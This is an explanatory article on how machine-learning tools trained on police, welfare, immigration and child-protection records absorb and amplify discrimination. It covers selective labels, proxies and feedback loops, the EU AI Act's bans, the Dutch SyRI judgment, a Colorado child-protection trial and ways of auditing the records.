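# Discrimination that AI learns from past enforcement records, and how developers can guard against it

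## How enforcement records are made and what is built from them

An enforcement record is an entry that an authority makes when it stops, searches, arrests, investigates, audits or sanctions someone. Police forces, benefit offices, tax authorities, immigration services and child-protection agencies all keep such records. Some of these bodies now use them for machine learning, a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. The predictions help staff decide which street to patrol, which driver to stop or which benefit claim to investigate.

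These records reflect both what people did and where the authority was looking. If police search one ethnic group far more often than others, their files will contain more of that group's offences per person, even if everyone offends at the same rate. A model built on those files will then rate members of the group as riskier. Marginalised groups, meaning people who have less power and face more official suspicion, are most exposed to this. They include ethnic minorities, migrants, Indigenous peoples, disabled people and people on benefits.

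### From an act to an entry

A record of wrongdoing is complete only if someone breaks a rule, an authority looks, an officer writes it down, and somebody pursues the case. Unequal treatment can enter at any of these four points.

Discrimination can enter enforcement records even at the first step, when legislators decide what counts as an offence, because they can create offences that only some people can commit. In British India, people on a police register could go to prison for leaving their assigned area without a pass, a penalty their unregistered neighbours did not face.

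Enforcement records depend most on where authorities look when no victim will come forward. Drug possession and undeclared work, for example, come to light mainly when somebody checks. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average crime levels, where the police register more crime than elsewhere because they pay it extra attention. An authority's idea of what looks suspicious skews its records in the same way. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the US Border Patrol has had people stopped for taking remote back roads, driving a hired car or making a quick trip to the border area. People with family or customers near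 the border routinely make such trips.

A Texas sheriff's deputy testified that when a federal tip had prompted a stop, he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his report, which acknowledges a tip without revealing who gave it. Anyone who later analyses such reports will find a traffic violation and little trace of the real reason for the stop. In other cases officers write nothing. In *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India and Others* (2024), a judgment on caste discrimination in prisons, the Supreme Court of India quoted an earlier ruling on crimes against the lowest castes and tribal communities. According to that ruling, many victims never complain, out of fear, ignorance or police apathy, and when they do, officers are reluctant to register the complaint or do not record it accurately. Police records can therefore undercount a group's members as victims while overcounting them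 as suspects.

Records also depend on whether anyone pursues the case. Tau and Burke describe a driver for a small trucking company whom Texas police stopped at Border Patrol's request. The search turned up no contraband, but an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, so he counts as an offender in a dataset of arrests but not in a dataset of charges. Charges and convictions are distorted in other ways. The Indian judges observed that poor investigations of caste crimes lead to acquittals, which then feed a false belief that the complaints were invented.

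### How a model learns from labelled cases

Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the usual illustration, a spam filter. People mark many e-mails as "spam" or "not spam". That mark is the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. The model's inputs are called features, such as the phrases in a message or the address it came from. During training, the computer finds which features tend to go with which label. It then calculates how closely a new message's features match those of past spam. A fraud model works the same way, with "worth investigating" as the label and facts about the claimant as the features. The computer has no access to anything behind the label, so a model trained on the label "arrested" predicts arrests.

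Training data can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the labels record unfair decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its earlier admission files to build a program that sorted applications. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The British Medical Journal commented that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". In other datasets, every entry may be accurate, but the collection is still unbalanced because the authority scrutinized some people more closely than others. A developer who only checks each entry for errors will miss this imbalance.

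A proxy is a measure that stands in for another. An arrest is a proxy for an offence. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, so deleting the ethnicity column from a dataset often changes little. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage, even when they outperform colleagues in other respects.

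In discrimination law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex, while indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The lateness rule would be indirect discrimination if the company could not justify it. Models trained on enforcement records mostly raise concerns about indirect discrimination, since few developers would now include ethnicity as a reason for suspicion.

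Responsibility is usually split between the developer, who builds the tool, and the deployer, the authority that uses it, though one body may be both. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an organisation often deploys a system after many important choices about it have already been made. The developer typically chooses the label and the features, while the deployer decides whom to check and therefore what the next batch of records will contain.

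### Two groups with the same error rate

A hypothetical example shows how much records can differ from behaviour. Two groups each have 10,000 benefit claimants and 500 wrong claims. Investigators check a random 20% of group A and a random 5% of group B, and they recognise every wrong claim they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
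| Claimants checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims found (on average) | 100 | 25 |
| Found, as a share of all claimants | 1% | 0.25% |
| Found, as a share of those checked | 5% | 5% |

Suppose a developer labels everyone without a recorded wrong claim as honest. The 400 undetected wrong claims in group A and the 475 in group B then enter the training data as honest claims. The model learns a risk of 1% for A and 0.25% for B, so A appears four times as risky. This difference comes entirely from the checking. With random checks, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of people checked, and that share is 20% in A and 5% in B.

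Suppose the agency divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the model's estimates. It will again send 2,000 to group A and 500 to group B, find 100 and 25 wrong claims, and take this as confirmation of the estimates. This is a simple feedback loop, in which a tool's output determines what the authority records next. The burden falls on honest people. Each group has 9,500 of them, and investigators look into 1,900 in group A but only 475 in group B.

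If the checks were random, a developer who trains the model only on claimants who were checked gets the right answer, 5% for both groups. But suppose investigators had checked people in group B only on strong tip-offs, and found 100 wrong claims in 500 checks. The same method would then give 20% for B and 5% for A, making B look four times as risky. The outcome is known only for the people the authority chose to check, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. Investigators usually choose people because something looked wrong, so a developer can't assume that the checked cases are a fair sample.

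### A group made suspect by register

The government of colonial India wrote this kind of imbalance into law, whereas the one in the example could have arisen by accident. Under the *Criminal Tribes Act, 1871*, a local government with "reason to believe" that a tribe, gang or class was "addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences" could ask the Governor General in Council for permission to declare it criminal. No court could question the declaration once the government had published it. A magistrate could then draw up a register of the members, which the district police superintendent kept. Anyone who objected to being on the register had to complain to the same magistrate, whose decision a commissioner could review.

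Local governments could confine registered people to set limits, make them carry passes and answer roll-calls, and have their homes inspected. A police officer or village watchman could arrest, without a warrant, any registered person found outside those limits without a pass. A first breach of the rules carried up to six months' imprisonment, a fine or a whipping. Only registered people could commit these breaches, so any count of offences by community would have made the registered tribes look more criminal than their neighbours, whatever else either group did.

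A 1911 Act extended the system to all of British India and let officials take registered people's fingerprints, and the government eventually notified around 150 tribes and castes, as the Supreme Court of India recounts. The government in Bhopal made men and women in its settlements answer to a constable four times between 6 pm and 6 am. After independence, a government committee toured the affected regions and reported in 1951 that, apart from "a few hardened criminals", the members of these tribes were as good as other people of the same economic and social status. It found that officials had notified many families with no criminal history, and that children became members at birth. India repealed the law on 31 August 1952 (Gandee, 2018), and the communities became known as denotified tribes.

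The committee wanted a replacement that would apply to all habitual offenders "without any distinction based on caste, creed or birth". Some provinces had already moved in that direction. Madras, for example, had passed what is now *The Tamil Nadu Restriction of Habitual Offenders Act, 1948*. This approach classified people by conduct instead of birth, but the old meaning survived in official rules. A Kerala prison rule counted "any person of a Criminal tribe" as a habitual criminal, at the government's discretion. The Supreme Court of India (2024) concluded that "habitual offender" in several prison manuals referred to people from denotified or wandering tribes. It confined the term in prison rules to the meaning given in state habitual-offender laws, struck down the other definitions, and directed police to ensure that members of denotified tribes are not arbitrarily arrested.

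In files from a prison that applied the older definition, a field marked "habitual offender" could carry the 1871 classification into a new model even if no column mentions a tribe. A developer could miss this because the neutral wording makes the field look like a summary of someone's conduct.

### The tools now in use

In February 2026 Alex Murray, the UK police lead on AI, acknowledged that crime-fighting technology will contain bias and promised stronger safeguards and oversight (Jones, 2026, *Police Chief vows to tackle AI bias in crime-fighting tech*). Murray is also interim director of Police.AI, a new national centre with £115 million of government funding that is to make approved AI tools available to all 43 forces in England and Wales (Science & Technology in Policing, 2026, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*). Central approval makes testing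 more important, because a fault that the centre misses could reach every force.

The most familiar tools are crime maps, which use the type, place and time of past crimes to mark areas where more seem likely. Commanders then send patrols there. Other tools score individuals, for instance by their estimated chance of committing an offence or becoming a victim of one. According to ITPro's *UK police warn of bias in AI tools*, an earlier report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, found that models may absorb arresting officers' prejudices from existing records, and that sending officers to predicted hot spots can itself lead to more arrests.

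Outside policing, a benefit-fraud score ranks claims by how closely they resemble claims that investigators previously found to be wrong. Tax authorities can select returns for audit in the same way. As in the 20,000-claimant example, the agency learns the truth only about the cases it investigates.

The US Border Patrol now uses software to prompt vehicle stops. Cameras across the country record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or choice of roads seems suspicious. Agents may pass the tip to local police, who find a traffic violation to justify the stop. Tau and Burke could not determine exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route, so it is unclear how much past stops shaped the algorithm. One former official compared the algorithm to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to form in the field. US Customs and Border Protection, the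 Border Patrol's parent agency, says that a strict policy framework, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers.

*A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Department of Homeland Security "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" in Washington State and Texas that analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police. After one such tip, the Montana Highway Patrol stopped a man for a partly obstructed number plate, found cannabis and charged him with driving under the influence. He learned of the tip only from a document disclosed during his prosecution.

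Nobody outside the agency can say how often these stops find anything. A former agent told Tau and Burke that plate patterns led to contraband 85% of the time once he had learned to read them. A former official from another sector knew of no successes based on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had just searched a car and found nothing remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These are only recollections and remarks. Measuring the hit rate, the share of checks that find what officers were looking for, would require records that separate stops prompted by tip-offs from ordinary traffic stops, and officers have sometimes written their reports to conceal the difference.

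Immigration authorities also use software to rank cases, people or places for attention. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has a tool called ELITE, made by the software company Palantir. It compiles dossiers on potential deportation targets and maps where they may live, giving each address a confidence score. In the opinion article *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) argues that such scores are replacing officers' own judgment. His best evidence is testimony from a deportation officer who had used ELITE to choose where to carry out raids and said he did not know what data its recommendations were based on. The score estimates where a person lives, not whether they have broken a rule, so officers who rely on a wrong score raid someone else's home.

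## Deciding whether the tool should be built

Before choosing data or methods, a developer has to decide whether to build the tool at all. That means asking four questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one makes the rest pointless. Does the law forbid the use? What will happen to the people the tool flags? Would a method that makes no predictions do the job? Would the tool do better than the officials who decide now? Police forces tend to ask these questions too late. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, observe that forces rarely consult affected communities at the design stage, before sunk costs make it hard to change course.

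### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses, including some predictions that an individual will offend (Article 5(1)(d)). This ban applies only when three conditions are met: someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it; the system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence; and the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt or type of car. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and penalties applied from 2 August that year, according to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

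Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their behaviour, finances or movements. Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, it includes applying a pattern learned from other people's past crimes to a particular person. A model trained on crime records that scores individuals is therefore profiling them.

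Whether a tool is banned therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Typically, the police already have reason to suspect the person. Using other information can also take a tool outside the ban, but the Commission wants that information to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a token input is not enough. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and courts may interpret the ban differently.

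According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover predictions about places, administrative offences or companies, as long as they do not target individuals. The whole Act also exempts systems that serve only national security. For policing, the exemption for places matters most, because crime maps can repeat the imbalance in the records without assessing any individual. Vieth-Ditlmann's *Predictive Policing* reports that police use such maps in Berlin and other German cities. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that a system outside the ban will still count as high-risk, a category with its own duties. The Commission's guidelines support this only for tools that assess people, so developers of crime maps should not assume that their tools will count as high-risk.

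Where national law treats a false benefit claim as an administrative matter, Article 5(1)(d) does not apply, but the Act's ban on social scoring may. Article 5(1)(c) forbids scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics if they lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from whether the household has an internet connection. The agency could lawfully use data that is relevant to the benefit. Another of the Commission's examples is an agency that uses parents' social behaviour in many settings to identify children at risk, and then removes children over minor failings such as missed doctors' appointments.

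### The SyRI judgment

A use that no AI law bans can still breach human rights law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the system worked in two phases. Tax, welfare and other authorities first sent data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, merged the files and compared them with a risk model. The bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and passed them to the Ministry of Social Affairs, which examined them further. The result was a "risk notification" that someone was worth investigating.

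The government gave a few examples of risk indicators. One was that someone with multiple garages who had also owned multiple vehicles had "probably" concealed assets. But the government kept the real risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's own method secret, even from the judges.

The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that it makes sense for the state to use new technology. But the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, and the legislation did not strike one, mainly because it was too opaque. Nobody outside could check which facts raised a person's risk, and the state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them. The legislation also allowed 17 broad categories of data, with too few limits on how the authorities could use them. The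 judges saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, and noted that the authorities had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

The judges identified a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. They also left open whether a risk notification was the kind of fully automated decision that EU data protection law restricts. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. It lost little by doing so, since the system had apparently never uncovered much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the judgment has few formal consequences for other systems, and that a court might approve a similar one if the government were more open about it. If an agency would refuse to explain a model to a judge, that is a reason for a developer not to build it.

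### What a flag does, and whether prediction is needed

If the use is lawful, the next question is what happens to the people the tool flags, because the same score can lead to an offer of help or to financial ruin. The European Commission counts even being singled out for extra inspections as unfavourable treatment. It also describes a more severe case, in which a tax authority scores parents for child-benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality. The authority stops their childcare benefit, demands repayment and denies them the usual repayment arrangements, which drives many families into debt. The example closely resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

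How often a tool will be used also matters. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and that the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. If that error rate held all year, about 11,000 assessments would have been wrong.

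Some of these jobs don't need a prediction. A benefit office that wants to find couples who falsely claim to live apart can compare addresses in two registers. This check doesn't rely on past investigations, though it still needs a legal basis. An agency that wants to deter false claims can check a random sample, which gives every claimant the same chance of being checked. As Jorgensen and colleagues note, police can find places with persistent violence by combining their own data with hospital and ambulance records, without forecasting where the next crime will happen.

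An agency can also change the question it uses the tool to answer. Participants in one study suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job, instead of who will reoffend. Britain's probation assessments already include questions about housing and benefits to identify such needs.

A method that doesn't use AI can also work poorly. British police have long used a checklist called DASH to identify victims of domestic abuse at high risk of serious harm. It has little predictive value, and a series of tragedies raised concerns that it missed people in danger. In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommended a better checklist, but 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH in August 2025.

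### The case for refusing and the case for building

Opponents first argue that an agency can correct wrong entries in its records but cannot add offences it never looked for. In the earlier example of 20,000 claimants, 875 wrong claims went undetected, and the files do not show whose they were. Any statistical repair therefore depends on an assumption about what the agency missed.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. The makers of British reoffending tools leave race out of the inputs and validate the tools for different ethnic groups. But the tools rely on arrests and convictions, so they compound any bias in those records, as Jorgensen and colleagues explain. The predictions will then look accurate to a developer who checks them against later arrests.

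The other half of the argument is that a score gives an officer's hunch more authority. A court or a supervisor can challenge a hunch that is presented as one, but once a computer has turned it into a score, it looks like an independent finding. The officer may also be unable to explain the score, as was the deportation officer who used ELITE.

For these reasons, a coalition led by the campaign groups Fair Trials and European Digital Rights asked for a complete ban on predictive policing systems while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* quotes the coalition's warning that predictions about people or areas can lead to surveillance, stop and search, and fines. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* concludes that both place-based and person-based systems lead to racial and socio-economic profiling. The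 EU adopted a much narrower ban than these groups wanted.

Supporters of building the tool reply that refusing leaves in place the process that produced the records. Officials without a score still use discretion, which is harder to examine than a model. A developer can rerun a model thousands of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker's judgment. The developer can also measure the model's errors for each group before anyone relies on it, and correct it for every office at once. The present process also fails people the agency should protect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that the authorities did not investigate.

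This reply depends on someone inspecting the model. In principle an outsider could have tested SyRI, but the government didn't allow it. For the child-protection tool that Grimon and Mills studied, the full list of candidate inputs is public, but the designers agreed with the county not to disclose which ones the final model uses.

The disagreement is easiest to resolve when someone other than the agency records the harm. A developer can then compare the tool with the present process using evidence that does not depend on where the agency has looked. Hospital records sometimes provide this. For drug possession or undeclared work, such evidence is scarce, and the case for refusing to build the tool is much harder to rebut.

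### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence for building such a tool comes from a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone there reports a concern about a child, a team of about five social workers discusses the report, usually the next weekday morning, and decides within minutes whether to investigate. Teams investigate about 30% of reports. An investigation can be intrusive and occasionally ends with the child in foster care.

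The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The developers trained the tool on about 500,000 entries from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report. When comparing a child whom the agency later removed with one whom it did not, the tool ranked the removed child higher about 76% of the time. It used several hundred candidate features, but not race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The features included nothing about the new allegation, which the team read aloud before looking up the score.

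Grimon and Mills randomised access by household. The first time a family appeared, the system assigned it to a group whose scores the team could see or to a control group whose scores stayed hidden, and the family kept that status if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. A coding error affected the assignment of some families, so the researchers excluded some children and adjusted the estimates for the number of siblings. Using the tool was voluntary. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of cases where it was available, and they probably looked at it more often than that.

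To measure harm, the researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Outcome | Change with access to the score | p-value |
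|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Urgent, emergency or trauma admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits coded as maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |

All the estimates are in the same direction, but only the combined index passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only narrowly. The researchers had specified the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them. The 21% fall in injury admissions, which they report in their abstract, is suggestive. They also found 60% fewer children in the worst-off 1%, which is a statistically strong result, but one they had not planned to test. They detected no effect on later removals, but the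 trial was too small to detect one reliably.

The social workers seem to have chosen better among the cases, rather than simply following the score. They carried out no more investigations overall, and no more of children with high scores. Visiting investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases instead of 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards than their counterparts in the control group. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty.

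The results for differences between groups are weaker. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had higher levels of harm, and Black children probably did too. Access to the score appeared to shrink these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from an error in how the statistical software handled the comparison.

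Among children with below-median scores, teams in the trial that couldn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams that could see it investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared here may have had as few as 23. The result is a reason to repeat the trial in a county with a larger Black population, but it is weak evidence that the tool would have the same effect elsewhere.

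The trial does not show that the score was fair. The developers trained it on removals, which the agency decided. If caseworkers had removed children from some groups too readily, the model would have learned that pattern. Higher scores did go with more hospital-recorded harm in each of the main groups, which is reassuring, but a given score could still mean a different level of harm in different groups. Grimon and Mills also calculated that if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the social workers did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. The trial therefore supports giving a possibly biased score to teams who have other information and the final say, but not letting the score decide.

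The trial also doesn't show whether the prediction was necessary. The score mostly condensed a family history that workers could already look up, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number drew attention to that history. No group in the trial received a plain summary of the history instead of the score, and a developer who repeats the experiment should include such a group.

This evidence applies even less to police and fraud tools, because their flags usually lead to sanctions and the agency often has no outside measure of harm. Such an agency can at least compare the tool with its own staff before launch, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model.

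### Where a mixed group drew the line

People who would be affected by a tool may weigh these questions differently from the agency that wants it. Jorgensen and colleagues held a one-day workshop in the UK, where rules on police AI are mostly voluntary, with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Small mixed groups considered 13 uses of AI in policing with racial bias in mind. They rated uses green (low risk, deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), though not every group rated every use.

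| Use | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether an individual will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mapping crime hot spots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Analysing public data for community sentiment | 4 | 1 | 0 |

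Predicting reoffending was the only use that participants rejected outright, since every group that rated it marked it red. The paper's abstract describes two others as rejected "outright", but the groups disagreed about those and rated them above medium risk on average.

Reoffending differed from the other uses in that participants objected to the idea itself. They thought that bias was "baked into" it and doubted that it would prevent any reoffending. They accepted the aim of hot-spot maps, which is to plan where to send resources, but objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as success. They were more comfortable when a map drew on wider data and served agencies besides the police. On facial recognition, most groups insisted that police use it only for high-harm crime and be open about who is on the watchlist. Those conditions need continual checking. In March 2026,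 after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found that it performed significantly differently for Black people.

Across the 13 uses, participants kept asking whether a tool works, whether it brings a real benefit and whether everyone shares that benefit. They were warier of tools that might replace an officer's judgment than of tools that inform it. They were stricter about predictions about individuals than the EU, which permits some predictions of reoffending if they do not rest solely on profiling. Neither the participants nor the EU went as far as campaigners, who want to ban predictions about places.

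The organisers recruited the raters mainly through the networks of a police programme on racial disparities, so the community representatives were people willing to work with the police on reform. People who think communities should oppose these tools rather than help assess them were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues say it would be a misuse of their work to cite it as support for adopting any technology, or as proof that a force has consulted the public.

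## Checking whom the records over-count

Participants in the British workshop accepted the purpose of crime maps but objected to drawing them from arrests. A developer can find out how far that objection applies to a particular set of records before training anything on them. The check has four steps:

1. Find out who made each entry and under what policy.
2. Separate the incidents that the public reported from those that officers discovered.
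3. Mark the periods in which courts or investigators found the authority's practices unlawful.
4. Compare the records with a measure that the authority did not produce.

Only the comparison shows how large a distortion is. The other steps show where to expect one.

### Who made the entry, and how the incident came to light

A crime can be missing from a police database because the victim never reported it or because officers never recorded the complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. A log of rejected complaints would reveal the working-class cases, but finding crimes that nobody reported would require a survey of residents. The paper's model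 combines reporting and recording into one step because outside researchers can almost never get the information needed to separate them. A developer working for the police is in a better position to request that information.

Managers' targets also shape the records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers said that pressure to cut crime every year had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, and some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. The files would then contain too few serious crimes and too many minor arrests, and no column would show why. A developer therefore needs the recording rules and performance targets for each year, and the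 name of the unit that made each entry.

Simple misclassification can be just as hard to detect. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The misclassification came to light only in 2015, when the force was already working with PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. Nobody has established whether PredPol's system used those records.

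The next step is to separate incidents the public reports from those officers discover. Officers discover incidents only where they go. Ensign and colleagues (2017) write in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that neighbourhoods with no officers "will contribute no incidents to the data". A burglary report, however, can come from any street. Ugwudike, in *Algorithms, policing, and race*, describes over-patrolling and over-searching as distinct practices that bring racialised people into the records. A developer can look for over-patrolling in patrol hours per resident, and for over-searching in the share of encounters that end in a search.

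Some entries don't fit clearly into either category. If a resident calls about a "suspicious" man and an officer searches him and finds cannabis, the record stems from both a public report and a police search. The makers of HunchLab, another crime-prediction product, stated that calls from the public are free of enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues object that callers have biases of their own. Giving such cases their own code is safer than counting them as public reports.

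### Records from periods of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues looked for American police forces that had used or developed predictive tools while under investigation, or under a court-monitored settlement, for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. They found thirteen jurisdictions, including New York, Chicago and Baltimore. They then compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about each tool. In nine jurisdictions, data from the unlawful period was available to train or inform the tool. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

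Secrecy usually prevented the researchers from checking whether the data available to a tool actually went into it. Their strongest case is Chicago. From 2012 the Chicago police used versions of a "Strategic Subject List", which scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. The inputs included earlier arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, the person's age at their latest arrest, and gang affiliation. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois examined stops from 2012 to 2014 and concluded that many were unlawful and that these fell disproportionately on Black residents. The US Department of Justice later reviewed records from 2011 to 2016. It found that officers had a pattern of using unconstitutional force and that video contradicted some of their reports.

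When the data became public in 2017, it covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under thirty had a score. The list was also meant to identify likely victims, so that figure alone does not show that the scores were wrong. But most of the inputs were arrests rather than convictions, so an unlawful stop that led to an arrest could raise someone's score even if the case later failed.

Unlawful policing can also leave crimes out of the records. In New Orleans, the Justice Department found excessive force and unlawful stops that fell heavily on Black residents, and also that police failed to respond adequately to violence against women. Records can also carry problems from one force to another. Maricopa County in Arizona shares data and police resources with neighbouring forces, so a developer who checks only the client's own history would miss problems in data the client has imported.

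When a settlement or court order requires a department to change its practices, hardly anyone considers what to do with the records it made before. A developer can mark the records from the unlawful years, train the model with and without them, and check whether the same people or streets still rank highest. A large change in the ranking means those records strongly affect the predictions. If the ranking doesn't change much, the remaining records may reflect the same practices.

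Jeffrey Brantingham, who researches crime prediction, argues that the field should work hard to detect and correct biases in police data before rejecting it. Richardson and colleagues doubt this is possible when several kinds of manipulation overlap, and they treat known misconduct as a reason to distrust the rest of a force's data. Their position is persuasive when the developer has no evidence from outside the force's files to test a correction against.

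### Oakland's drug arrests and a health survey

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a measure of drug offences in Oakland, California, that was independent of police records. They built a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US public health survey, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid, and compared that map with the police department's drug arrests for 2010.

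The maps looked very different. Arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters. But estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with how many people lived in each square.

To see what a model would learn from the arrests, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes to flag the map squares with the highest predicted crime rates for the next day. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The algorithm didn't use race, but place acted as a proxy for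 it. When they simulated patrols adding new entries to the records, the predictions became even more concentrated.

The comparison depends on several assumptions. National survey rates may not apply to Oakland. Some people hide drug use from surveys, although Lum and Isaac argue that they have far more reason to hide it from the police. Lum's HRDAG summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), adds that the estimates assume people commit drug crimes where they live. The survey also measures drug use, whereas drug arrests can include selling, which may be more concentrated. These weaknesses could explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to produce a 200-fold difference.

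The study is weaker evidence about PredPol's product because Lum and Isaac did not use any of the company's actual predictions (The Markup, 2021). PredPol has also said that it excludes drug offences and traffic citations. Oakland's council nevertheless voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

A developer who copies the method can divide a group's share of the records by its share of the offences according to the outside measure. If a group accounts for 30% of a city's drug users and 60% of its drug arrests, the ratio is 2, which means the records over-count the group by a factor of two.

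### The data behind British tools

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive policing tools. Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* reports that 32 of these forces had used predictions about places and 11 had used predictions about people.

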